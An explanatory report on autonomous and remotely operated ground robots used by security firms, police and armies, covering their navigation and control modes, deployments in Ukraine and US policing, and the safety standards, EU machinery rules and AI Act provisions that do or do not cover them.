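# Autonomous Ground Robots in Security, Policing and War: Standards, Oversight and Liability

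## What are autonomous ground robots, and who uses them to guard, police and fight?

An autonomous ground robot is a land machine that uses its own sensors and software to move and do at least part of its job without a person steering it all the time. Some have wheels or tracks, and some walk on four legs. Companies use them to patrol car parks and offices, police forces use them to approach suspected bombs, and armies use them to carry ammunition, wounded soldiers or guns. Military writers call them unmanned or uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). A person drives many of these machines by remote control for most or all of a job, so calling them "autonomous" can be misleading. Whether someone was steering, only watching, or not there at all affects which rules apply and who is responsible for an accident.

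Lawyers have no settled definition of a robot. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari of the American market as of 2023, cites scholars who doubt that a good one exists. It adopts a working description known as "sense, think, act", under which a robot is a machine that takes in its surroundings, processes the readings and then does something physical. This description is of limited legal use because it covers bomb-disposal robots, self-driving cars and surgical robots alike.

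### How a ground robot finds its way

The sensors are usually cameras and a satellite positioning receiver, often with thermal imaging or radar. Software uses their readings to estimate where the robot is and which ground around it is passable, then picks a path and sends commands to the motors. It repeats this as new readings arrive.

The AI KIT module, which the Ukrainian manufacturer TENCORE fits to its TerMIT ground robot, is a working example of these steps. According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), the module searches off-road for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles. It assesses whether the robot can get through, and a predefined algorithm determines whether the robot proceeds and what it does if it cannot. The software does not have to identify an obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a wrecked vehicle, because a rough idea of its size and type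 is enough to work out whether the path is blocked. A thermal camera detects obstacles at night and in bad weather. This level of recognition is adequate for driving but would be far too crude for telling a soldier from a farmer, which is a reason to treat self-driving and self-aiming as separate problems.

Most robots also need a radio link that sends video to a person and commands back to the robot. The NATO Association of Canada says Ukraine's ground robots depend on network connections and GPS, among other things, and warns that an enemy can intercept the data, jam the signal or hijack the machine.

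When the link fails, a robot may stop and wait, return to where the signal last worked, or carry on, depending on how its maker programmed it. The right choice depends on the place. A patrol robot that halts in a shopping centre is mostly a nuisance, while a supply robot that halts within range of enemy drones will probably soon be destroyed. According to Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), TENCORE's chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said in November 2026 that the company's module detects a loss of signal and continues the mission from pre-programmed instructions, because nobody can predict where on a route the link will fail. Three weeks later the company told the same outlet that it was still working on robots that keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions its customers request need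 this ability. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the module can already handle a break in the link but not yet a whole mission without contact.

### From steering to leaving alone

In teleoperation, a remote operator steers the robot continuously, though software may help. Isaacs and colleagues describe "assisted teleoperation", in which the robot avoids a collision even when the operator is steering towards an obstacle, and "action support", in which it handles part of a task, such as gripping an object.

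Under supervised autonomy, the operator gives the robot a destination, monitors its progress and can override it or set a new goal. It is hard to determine how many robots one person can monitor this way. At higher levels of autonomy, the operator sets only a general goal, such as a nightly patrol, and the robot carries it out with nobody watching.

These modes describe what a robot is doing at a given moment, and the same machine can pass through several of them in an hour. A bomb technician might let a robot cross an empty car park on its own, take over at the door, and steer the arm by hand once the suspicious bag is in view. A lost link can also change the mode without anyone choosing it, because the operator can no longer supervise the robot.

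Control can also differ by function. An armed robot may drive itself to a firing position while a soldier aims and fires its gun through a camera. This matters in law because "autonomous weapon system" usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The robot in this example does not meet that definition, however far it drives itself, but a stationary gun would if its software picked the targets.

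### Guards and police

Private security is where robots most often work with nobody steering them. Isaacs and colleagues cite the K5, a wheeled robot from the American company Knightscope that carries thermal cameras and can patrol without human supervision. Robots from another firm, Cobalt, detect things like an open window or a person in a restricted area. By 2023, schools and universities were using patrol robots too, and in April of that year the New York Police Department announced that a K5 would patrol Times Square and its subway station.

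It is doubtful whether such patrols prevent crime. Knightscope credited its robots in Huntington Park, California, with a 46% fall in crime reports and a 27% rise in arrests. Isaacs and colleagues are rightly sceptical, because nobody independent had checked the figures. The city's police chief also conceded that the robot had led to few arrests, although it had helped police investigate people who tipped it over.

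Outside patrol work, police mostly use remotely operated robots, chiefly for bomb disposal. Seattle's bomb squad introduced a four-legged Spot robot, made by Boston Dynamics, in November 2026. Technicians can operate it from up to a mile away, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026), and it climbs stairs, opens doors and fits in a pickup truck. Some of the squad's other robots are nearly twenty years old. TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reports that the new one cost $360,000 and that the squad already plans to buy another. Police have seldom armed such robots, but in 2016 officers in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

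American federal agencies are buying the same model. ABC News reported in *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026) that in August 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was looking to spend up to $2 million on robot dogs of a make that the Secret Service already uses. Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that by late September ICE had a contract to use Spot to search places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels at the Mexican border.

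In October the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, announced that it had brought first responders to the border city of El Paso to assess another robot built on Spot. Although the department presents the work as part of its research on autonomous systems, responders move the robot remotely, according to the department's own account, carried by Newsroom America as *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). The assessment also covered mobile ad hoc networks, in which radios relay one another's signals, because ordinary radio coverage can be unreliable deep inside a building. Unreliable links are therefore a problem for civilian users too, and the department was assessing a better link as a possible solution.

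The police department in Raleigh, North Carolina, is exploring driverless patrol vehicles that would follow preset routes downtown and stream live video to its crime centre, *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* reports (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026). The plan, still a proposal in October 2026, would put a car-sized robot on public streets, driven by software while people in an office watched the video. Miami has already had some experience with an autonomous patrol vehicle. Police1, a trade site for officers, concludes that for other communities the question is "when, not if", but one city's experience is weak evidence for that.

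### Ukraine and the pull of jamming

The largest use with published figures is in Ukraine. Small attack drones have made the ground near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots now carry much of what trucks used to. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, as Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. On 8 December the ministry reported 31,769 missions for November, more than a thousand a day, and 203,019 since January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

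These numbers should be read with some caution. Units log each successful mission in the army's battlefield software and earn points that buy equipment, which gives them a reason to log everything. Specialists from Brave1, a state defence-technology cluster, verify the entries. Failed trips earn nothing, so the totals don't show how many robots are lost on the way.

The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. Ukrainian forces prefer to mount supporting weapons on robots during an assault because anyone who provides sustained fire from outside a prepared position is exposed to a strike, according to the analyst Jack Watling, quoted in Defense One (2025). In November 2026 Russian sources described an attack near Lyman by 28 armed Ukrainian robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons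 and some carrying explosives to detonate at the target (Defense Express, *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that no soldiers took part and that Russian drones won the encounter.

Russia also uses ground robots, but the numbers are unclear. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026. But as Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, the Ukrainian General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November. The two counts evidently measure different things, or one of them is wrong.

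Other armies are still testing ground robots in exercises. In Kenya, the British Army linked two tracked robots directly into its digital targeting network for the first time and used them as forward scouts. Szondy (2026) credits the robots with a tenfold speed-up in the army's targeting cycle (*AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*). These scouts don't fire weapons, but their sensors help choose targets for other weapons, so a rule that covered only armed robots would not apply to them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has come closer to full autonomy in a trial with four ground vehicles that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*).

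Very little of the Ukrainian effort appears to be autonomous. The ministry's totals do not separate missions by mode of control, but UNITED24 Media describes the machines as remotely operated. By November, TENCORE had delivered just over 20 of its autonomy modules to combat units, with another 210 scheduled. Even if each of those 20 had completed a mission every day in October, they would have accounted for about 2% of the month's total. Other makers' systems would raise that share, but it would take a very large number of them to make autonomous missions more than a small part of the total.

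Jamming is the main reason to expect change. A teleoperated robot depends on its link, and an enemy who cannot hit the robot can try to cut the signal. Vasylichenko calls operation under complete loss of signal and positioning the main function that users rely on. The company's best evidence is a mission in late August 2026, when soldiers of Ukraine's Achilles brigade sent TerMIT robots with the module along a front-line route. The trip took 17 hours. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* gives the distance as nearly 20 kilometres, so the average speed was little more than one kilometre an hour. TENCORE now calls the mission the first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots, though in November it had said only "maybe", as Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. The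 company also says that the module has saved more than 30% of one regiment's assets, but that figure comes from a satisfied commander, is reported by the firm that sells the product, and has no stated baseline.

Still, the military case for autonomy does not depend on one firm's numbers. Armies want autonomy most where the communications link is dead and nobody can supervise the robot or call it back. This makes the machines hard to regulate, because a rule that a person must always be able to step in would forbid the use for which armies are buying the technology. The lack of supervision may be tolerable for a robot carrying water, but armies have the same reason to automate the aiming of a robot carrying a gun.

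### Rules before an accident and claims after it

Calling a robot "approved" or "compliant" can mean very different things. A law binds everyone it covers, and the state can punish a breach with a fine, a ban or a prosecution. A law can also exempt some users, often police forces and armies. A standard is a technical document agreed by a standards body. It might specify, for example, how reliably a robot must stop when its sensor detects a person. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

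A certificate records that a particular product met particular requirements when it was checked. An outside laboratory may do the check or, for many products, the maker itself. A certificate for the battery is no evidence about the obstacle sensor. Finally, an organisation's own policy binds its staff, but a police chief who writes one can usually rewrite it, and a member of the public may have no way to enforce it.

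Seattle's city council approved the grant money for the bomb squad's robot in April 2026 after a review of privacy and security concerns. This was a political decision about a purchase and did not certify that the robot is safe to stand next to, though the two kinds of approval are easily confused.

Safety regulation aims to prevent injuries, while liability law settles who pays for them. Suppose that a patrol robot with a bad sensor runs over a visitor's foot. Regulation should have kept the robot off the site. Under liability law, the maker may owe compensation because the robot was defective, or the deployer (the company, police force or military unit that put the robot to use) may owe it for using the robot carelessly. The two systems overlap because a court may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done, so a company that ignored the standard may have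 to explain why.

The complaint that robots are "unregulated" can also refer to three different problems. Sometimes no rule exists, and a legislature or standards body would have to write one. Sometimes a good rule exists but exempts the police or the army, and someone would have to defend or remove the exemption. And sometimes a rule applies but nobody inspects for compliance, which another statute will not fix.

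## Which safety standards cover ground robots, and what do they leave out?

Most robot safety standards were written for factories and warehouses, where an employer can train everyone who works near a machine and keep everyone else away. A patrol robot works among people who have had no training and may not have noticed it. A few newer documents cover this situation, but several are still drafts, and the international ones mostly leave out police and military robots.

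### Who writes the standards

Safety standards for ground robots come mainly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committee for robotics, TC 299, divides safety work according to who may be near the robot. Nelson Shea (2020), who leads the group on industrial robots, described a separate group for service robots that has to allow for people of all ages and abilities. The industrial group can assume that the public is absent or restricted.

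ISO's committee on industrial trucks, rather than its robotics committee (TC 299), covers driverless forklifts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers much of the electrical side, including batteries and protective sensors. ISO lists the truck committee, several IEC committees and the engineers' association IEEE among TC 299's formal contacts.

In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, writes standards for industrial robots, and UL Standards & Engagement writes them for many consumer and commercial products. ASTM International is best known for test methods. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, an IEEE study group report, Prather and Keller (2025) propose that, for humanoid robots, ASTM should lead on tests, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. They worry that bodies working separately will produce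 conflicting requirements.

An ISO standard usually begins as a proposal. Experts in a working group write a working draft, the committee comments on a committee draft, and the national bodies then vote on a draft international standard and often on a final draft. The scope and requirements can change a good deal before the last vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a components company that sits on the working group for legged robots, describes meetings lasting several days at which manufacturers, safety engineers and other experts debate the wording.

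Safety standards are slow to write. The latest revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for factory robots, took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Taking part also requires time and travel, which favours companies with a product to sell over the pedestrians who will encounter it.

### Standards for closed workplaces

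ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, typically arms that weld or pack. The 2025 edition spells out requirements for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, and adds cybersecurity requirements. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not apply to law enforcement, the military or service robots in places open to the public.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts. The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots more broadly. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third and last part of the series, published in September 2026, sets out what companies using the robots must do in daily operation. ISO has begun an international standard on the same subject, ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, which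 was still a working draft in June 2026.

Robots that have to keep their balance fit none of these standards well. The usual emergency measure for a machine is to cut the power, but a legged robot may then collapse and hurt someone, whereas a wheeled one normally stays upright. The proposal for a new ISO standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, identifies gaps in the existing ones. ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers robots that serve people, does not apply in industrial workplaces.

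Work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 and had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that move on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by a person. The standard would therefore cover a four-legged robot that patrols a closed warehouse autonomously, but not a purely remote-controlled model with the same legs, even though both could fall on someone just as easily.

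### Standards for places open to the public

The first edition of ISO 13482, the obvious candidate for a robot in a shopping centre, fits a patrol robot badly. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) names three types in particular: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry a person. A robot that looks for intruders is hard to place among them.

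The second edition covers service robots in general, including those in professional use, so it should apply to a security company's patrol robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on, has clauses on collisions, loss of stability, navigation, cybersecurity and autonomous decisions. It does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and it has no requirements for operating in road traffic.

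The draft also excludes "military or public force application robots", which presumably includes police robots as well as army ones, so a robot built only for the police would not be covered. But the draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is in scope. A maker that sells the same robot dog to property managers and police departments would therefore apparently have to design it to the standard to claim compliance.

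It is unclear whether the second edition of ISO 13482 is out yet. ISO registered the final text for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as a final draft in June 2026. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar advertisement, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", which suggests that the industry expects publication this year but does not confirm it. The 2014 edition stays current until the new one replaces it.

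Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety cannot be a property of the machine alone, because a robot changes what people do and their reactions change what the robot perceives and does next. The standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable movement and wrong decisions, but Lee says it has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise from this interaction. Lee also asks whose way of walking and reacting the committee treats as normal, since older people are the main intended users of many care robots but are not systematically represented in the working groups.

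Some of this is too much to expect of a voluntary standard, which ISO cannot enforce. The 2024 draft also has a section on verification for most of its hazards, including autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. Lee's narrower point is harder to dismiss. A duty to verify that a robot behaves safely around people is of limited use without an agreed way to measure safe behavior. Lee's argument is about robots in homes, but streets are no easier to control. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

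The American and Canadian standard UL 3300 is further along. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) covers commercial robots, indoors and outdoors, that run without a trained person having to intervene. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that the standard classifies robots by height and mass and sets speed limits and obstacle-detection requirements for each class. Robots must also give visible and audible signals and respond appropriately when a child or a person with a disability does something unexpected.

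Unlike the ISO standards, UL 3300 has no general exclusion for police or military robots in its scope. According to a note in the standard, robots working as part of a security system may have to meet additional requirements, but the note does not specify them. In December 2025, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, added UL 3300 to the standards its recognised laboratories use for testing, according to UL Solutions' *Navigate robotics compliance standards and regulations*.

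The ISO 4448 series comes closest to describing a patrol robot's surroundings. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR)* (2024) covers wheeled and legged robots that deliver, clean or carry out surveillance among bystanders who are "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained". It includes robots that a person steers from out of sight. It also defines a "shy distance", the minimum gap a robot must try to keep from bystanders. A local authority would set the distance, and rules could use multiples of it, such as three shy distances for a robot following a person.

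However, this first part is a technical report that explains the approach and leaves the detailed rules to later parts. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed Part 3, on anticipating risks along a route, as a newly registered project. Part 5, which is meant to set out when robots may use footways, was still at the proposal stage in July 2026, more than two years after ISO received the proposal. Part 7, on how robots should behave on footways, was listed at the same stage in December 2024.

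Finally, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the working draft of ISO 25874, sets out requirements common to industrial and service robots. In machinery safety, a standard for a particular type of machine usually takes precedence over a general one like this where the two differ. The draft might therefore help with robots that neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 covers, but it excludes defence and military robots.

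### A legged patrol robot in a shopping street

Suppose a group of shop owners hires a security company, which sends a four-legged robot to patrol a pedestrian street on a Saturday afternoon. The robot navigates on its own, and a remote operator checks in when it raises an alert.

| Document | Latest known status | Does it reach this robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | No, it excludes service robots among the public |
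| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Published | No, it is for industrial trucks |
| R15.08 | Series complete, September 2026 | No, it is for industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, June 2026 | No, it covers the machine but not the street |
| ISO 13482:2014 | In force, June 2026 | Doubtful, it is for personal care robots |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft, June 2026 | Probably, if the deployer is private |
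| ISO 25874 | Working draft, June 2026 | Perhaps, where no specific standard applies |
| UL 3300 | Published | Yes, but security robots may need more |
| ISO/TR 4448-1:2024 | Published | Yes, but it is only an overview |

The security company could therefore ask the maker for a UL 3300 certificate today and an ISO 13482 certificate once the new edition is out. These may be enough for electric shock, fire and sharp edges, but the standards are much weaker on the hazards specific to this robot on this street.

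Falling is the clearest example of a hazard that the standards cover only in part. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at about 66 kg and warn that one could collapse onto a toddler or a pet. A four-legged robot is usually lighter and steadier, but it can still slip on a wet kerb. The draft of ISO 13482 has requirements for stability during travel, with a load and in a collision. However, Prather and Keller find no accepted set of performance measures and validation tests for robots that balance actively, and they call stability the critical bottleneck. An ISO technical report describes safety tests for the 2014 edition, but the manufacturer chooses which ones to run based on its own risk assessment and may use others instead. The locomotion tests in ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2016) are for wheeled robots indoors.

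Part 7 of the same series, still a committee draft in April 2025, describes a test for robots moving through crowds. The robot crosses a space where real people are walking, and the tester records how long it takes and how much the people change their speed. A robot that makes everyone step aside would do badly. The test does not measure safety, however. ISO requires the robot to comply with ISO 13482 first, or the tester to protect people by other means, so a good result would not show a city that the robot is safe. ISO says the published navigation tests are not applicable to verifying safety requirements either.

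The standards also lack an agreed test for deliberate interference. People may play pranks on a delivery robot, but a security robot will also meet people with a reason to disable it, and people in Huntington Park did tip one over. UL 3300 calls for makers to consider foreseeable misuse, and the ISO 13482 draft has clauses on unauthorised use and cybersecurity. Neither contains an agreed test in which someone shoves a legged robot near a pram, tapes over a camera or surrounds the robot so that it cannot retreat. The draft's two annexes with example tests cover boarding a lift and braking distance. A careful maker will devise its own shove test, but a buyer cannot compare the result with another maker's.

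Learned behaviour is the hardest hazard to test. How well a robot's trained software recognises people depends partly on how closely the street resembles the examples it was trained on, so a test on a sunny afternoon may reveal little about performance on a rainy evening. A software update can also change the behaviour of a robot that has already passed its tests. The ISO 13482 draft requires makers to deal with wrong autonomous decisions, but no document in the table gives an agreed method for showing that a trained model makes few enough of them.

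### What a performance level measures

Certificates often include a reliability grade, which readers can easily overinterpret. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions, such as stopping when a sensor detects an obstacle, from performance level a (the lowest) to e. The designer determines the level a function needs by estimating how severe an injury could be, how likely the dangerous situation is and whether a person could avoid it. The ISO 13482 draft follows this approach.

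Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, or one failure in every one to ten million hours of operation. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for example when a stuck relay keeps the stop command from reaching the motors.

For one robot this is a tiny risk, but a fleet accumulates hours quickly. If 1,000 robots each run for 8,000 hours a year, which is nearly round the clock, they run for 8 million hours in total. The expected number of dangerous failures per year is then:

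- at the better end of level d: 8,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.8
- at the worse end: 8,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 8

The figure is for one safety function. If each robot had four separate functions at level d, the fleet could have four times as many failures, between 3.2 and 32 a year. Most would injure nobody, because someone also has to be in the way while the function is broken, and regular self-checks can shorten that time. Level e would cut the failure rate by a factor of ten. A deployer with ten robots would expect one failure of a given function every 12 to 125 years, so having seen no failures is almost no evidence that the maker's estimate is right.

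The calculation covers only equipment that breaks. If a child crouches to tie a shoelace and the robot's software classifies the child as a bag, the robot keeps walking while its camera, processor and brakes all work as designed. The hourly figure for dangerous failures excludes this error, however often it happens.

Such errors could easily outnumber the failures. In an invented example, a robot passes 500 people an hour and fails to recognise one in 100,000, which would be a respectable error rate for a camera system. It would miss 0.005 people an hour, 5,000 times the upper limit for level d. Few of those misses would end in a collision, but the certificate would not show that they occur.

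Makers of factory vehicles often avoid the problem by using a simple laser scanner for the emergency stop. It halts the vehicle for any object in its path, without having to identify the object. This works well on a flat floor. On a robot that pitches as it walks and climbs steps, a scanner fixed to the body will sometimes point at the ground or over a small child's head. In a crowd, a robot that stops for everything may also never reach its destination, which gives its maker a reason to rely on more sophisticated software.

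Engineers have long recognised this gap. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The ISO 13482 draft refers to IEC TS 62998-1, a specification on sensors that protect people, which considers how dependably a sensor detects a person as well as whether its electronics fail. That is a useful start, but it does not limit how many misjudgements a patrol robot may make in a crowd.

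### Military and police robots

Armed forces have their own system-safety standards, so army robots still go through a safety process despite the military exclusions. The main American standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a programme to identify hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risk and have an official of suitable rank accept what remains. It also grades software by how much control it has. Software that controls dangerous hardware without any possibility of human intervention goes in the top category and, where a mishap could be severe, needs the most rigorous analysis and testing. Grading software this way is arguably a better approach to autonomy than using a failure rate alone. But the standard is a method for managing risk and does not specify how reliably a robot must tell soldiers from civilians.

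Interoperability standards are meant to ensure compatibility rather than safety. The US Army's Interoperability Profile for ground robots specifies common connectors and messages so that one controller can work with machines and attachments from several makers, but a robot can comply fully and still be unsafe. Compatibility may also add work for safety engineers, since a new sensor or weapon mount changes the machine they assessed.

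ISO 10218 and the ISO 13482 draft exclude police robots as well as military ones, but a city police department does not have a defence ministry's safety engineers. ASTM has test methods for emergency-response robots that measure, for instance, how well a robot climbs stairs or crosses rubble. These help a bomb squad choose a capable machine, but they do not test whether it is safe to use beside a crowd. A department can still require compliance with UL 3300 or ISO 13482 in a purchase contract, and it has little reason not to when buying an off-the-shelf patrol robot.

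## Does anyone have to approve a robot before it is used?

In most cases, nobody outside the manufacturer has to approve a robot before it is used. The European Union requires the maker of a patrol robot to show that the robot meets legal safety requirements, but the maker can often do the checking itself. In the United States, no federal agency assesses whether such a robot is safe to work among people before it goes on sale, and state and city rules mostly cover where it may travel. South Korea requires a certificate before a robot may use a public pavement.

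### The EU's machinery rules

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines machinery as almost any powered assembly with a moving part and a specific use, which covers ground robots. Cars and other road vehicles come under separate law, which generally requires a national authority to approve a model before sale. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive treats vehicles as machinery if they are not meant for roads or cannot exceed 25 km/h, and most patrol robots are slower than that.

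A maker must meet the "essential health and safety requirements" in an annex to the Regulation. It must first assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. If the robot's behaviour is meant to evolve after sale, the assessment must include the hazards this could foreseeably create. The maker must then design out hazards where possible, add protection against the rest and warn users about any remaining risk. An autonomous robot must also communicate its planned actions to its operators and have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely.

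These requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the maker only has to come as close as it can. This could matter a great deal for software that recognises people, because no such software is free of errors.

Once it has assessed the robot, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Buyers often take this mark for official approval, but it is the maker's own statement that the product meets the legal requirements. Whether an outsider has checked the statement depends on the type of machine:

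- If Annex I of the Regulation does not list the machine, the maker assesses it alone.
- If Part B of the annex lists it, as with many circular saws, the maker may assess it alone only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.
- If Part A lists it, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. The body may examine a sample of the design, audit the maker's quality system or inspect an individual machine.

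Neither part lists ground robots as such, but Part A lists safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Suppose two guard robots differ only in how they avoid people. One stops when an ordinary laser scanner detects an object in its path, so its maker can assess the whole robot without a notified body. The other uses a trained camera system to recognise people and stop. Its maker may need a notified body to assess that system, but not the legs or the battery.

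It is unclear whether the second maker needs one, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only software that keeps learning after sale or, more broadly, any safety function that the maker developed by training, even if the software no longer changes. The narrow reading would let many makers avoid an outside check, because they have good reason to freeze safety software once they have tested it. The broad reading fits the purpose of Part A better, since one ground for listing a product there is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and a frozen network can be as hard to assess as one that is still learning. But it is hard to describe software that no longer changes as "evolving".

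Official guidance should help, but it is late and will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status report from a company that sells compliance software, reported in November 2026 that the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The notes on autonomous mobile machines were also unfinished, just over two months before the Regulation applies.

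According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a meeting summary from an industry association, the Commission plans to cite some harmonised standards with restrictions where they do not cover newer requirements, such as those on AI and autonomous behaviour. A maker could then follow a cited standard in full and still have to prove the safety of its AI in some other way.

A buyer can tell which route the maker took by looking at the CE marking, which is followed by a notified body's identification number if one was involved. If there is no number, the maker did the assessment itself. For at least ten years after a sale, national authorities can demand the technical documentation, including source code if they need it to check compliance. They can act against an unsafe robot, but by then it is already in use.

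A security company that alters a robot it deploys can also take on the manufacturer's duties. If the company bolts a tall camera mast onto a robot dog and the robot then needs extra measures to keep it from tipping over, the change may count as a "substantial modification". The company then legally becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the modified robot. A software change can have the same effect if it creates a new hazard and the robot needs new protective devices that alter its safety controls.

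### Which police robots are exempt?

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, as well as machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The second exclusion depends on what the maker designed the robot for, so the buyer's identity alone does not determine whether it applies.

The Commission's guide to the old directive, which contains the same exclusion, explains that ordinary machinery remains covered when the police or the army use it. So a commercial robot dog that the maker also sells to factories needs a CE marking even if a police force buys it. *Military equipment*, from the British consultancy Conformance, describes a similar rule in the UK, which excludes equipment with only a military or police application but not dual-use equipment.

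A robot built for riot police is clearly excluded. A bomb-disposal robot is a harder case, because the guide interprets "police purposes" as maintaining order, and making a bomb safe is arguably a different job. Under the guide, firefighting machines remain covered even in countries where the fire service belongs to the military. The maker of a bomb-disposal robot would have a better case for the exclusion if it designed the robot solely for police squads, and would struggle to claim it if it also sold the robot to mining companies.

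A private guard robot is covered, even if it does much the same work as a police patrol robot. So a shopping centre's robot has to meet requirements that do not apply to a purpose-built police robot, which may be heavier and work in more volatile situations. Police robots need some exemptions, since a robot designed to force its way through a barricade cannot follow every rule for ordinary machines, but that does not justify exempting them from requirements they can meet, such as having reliable brakes.

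It is unclear how the rules apply to a commercial robot that the police later arm. The rules exclude the weapon, and the combination might count as a new machine built for police purposes. Either way, the maker's original assessment probably did not consider the weapon's recoil or added weight.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" AI systems. Under its product rules, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside "notified body" to assess it. A patrol robot's learned safety function is therefore not high-risk under these rules if it does not need a notified body, which again depends on what "self-evolving" means.

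The original AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements, which cover matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, directly to machinery from August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that most of it no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

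In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record to explain why. In the meantime, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

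The gap is smaller than Ståhl and Romani suggest, because the high-risk requirements had not yet applied to any product. The amendments also postponed those requirements to 2 August 2028 for products that remain directly under the AI Act, such as lifts and toys. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI rules no later than those products. Ståhl and Romani are more convincing when they say that nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry the requirements over.

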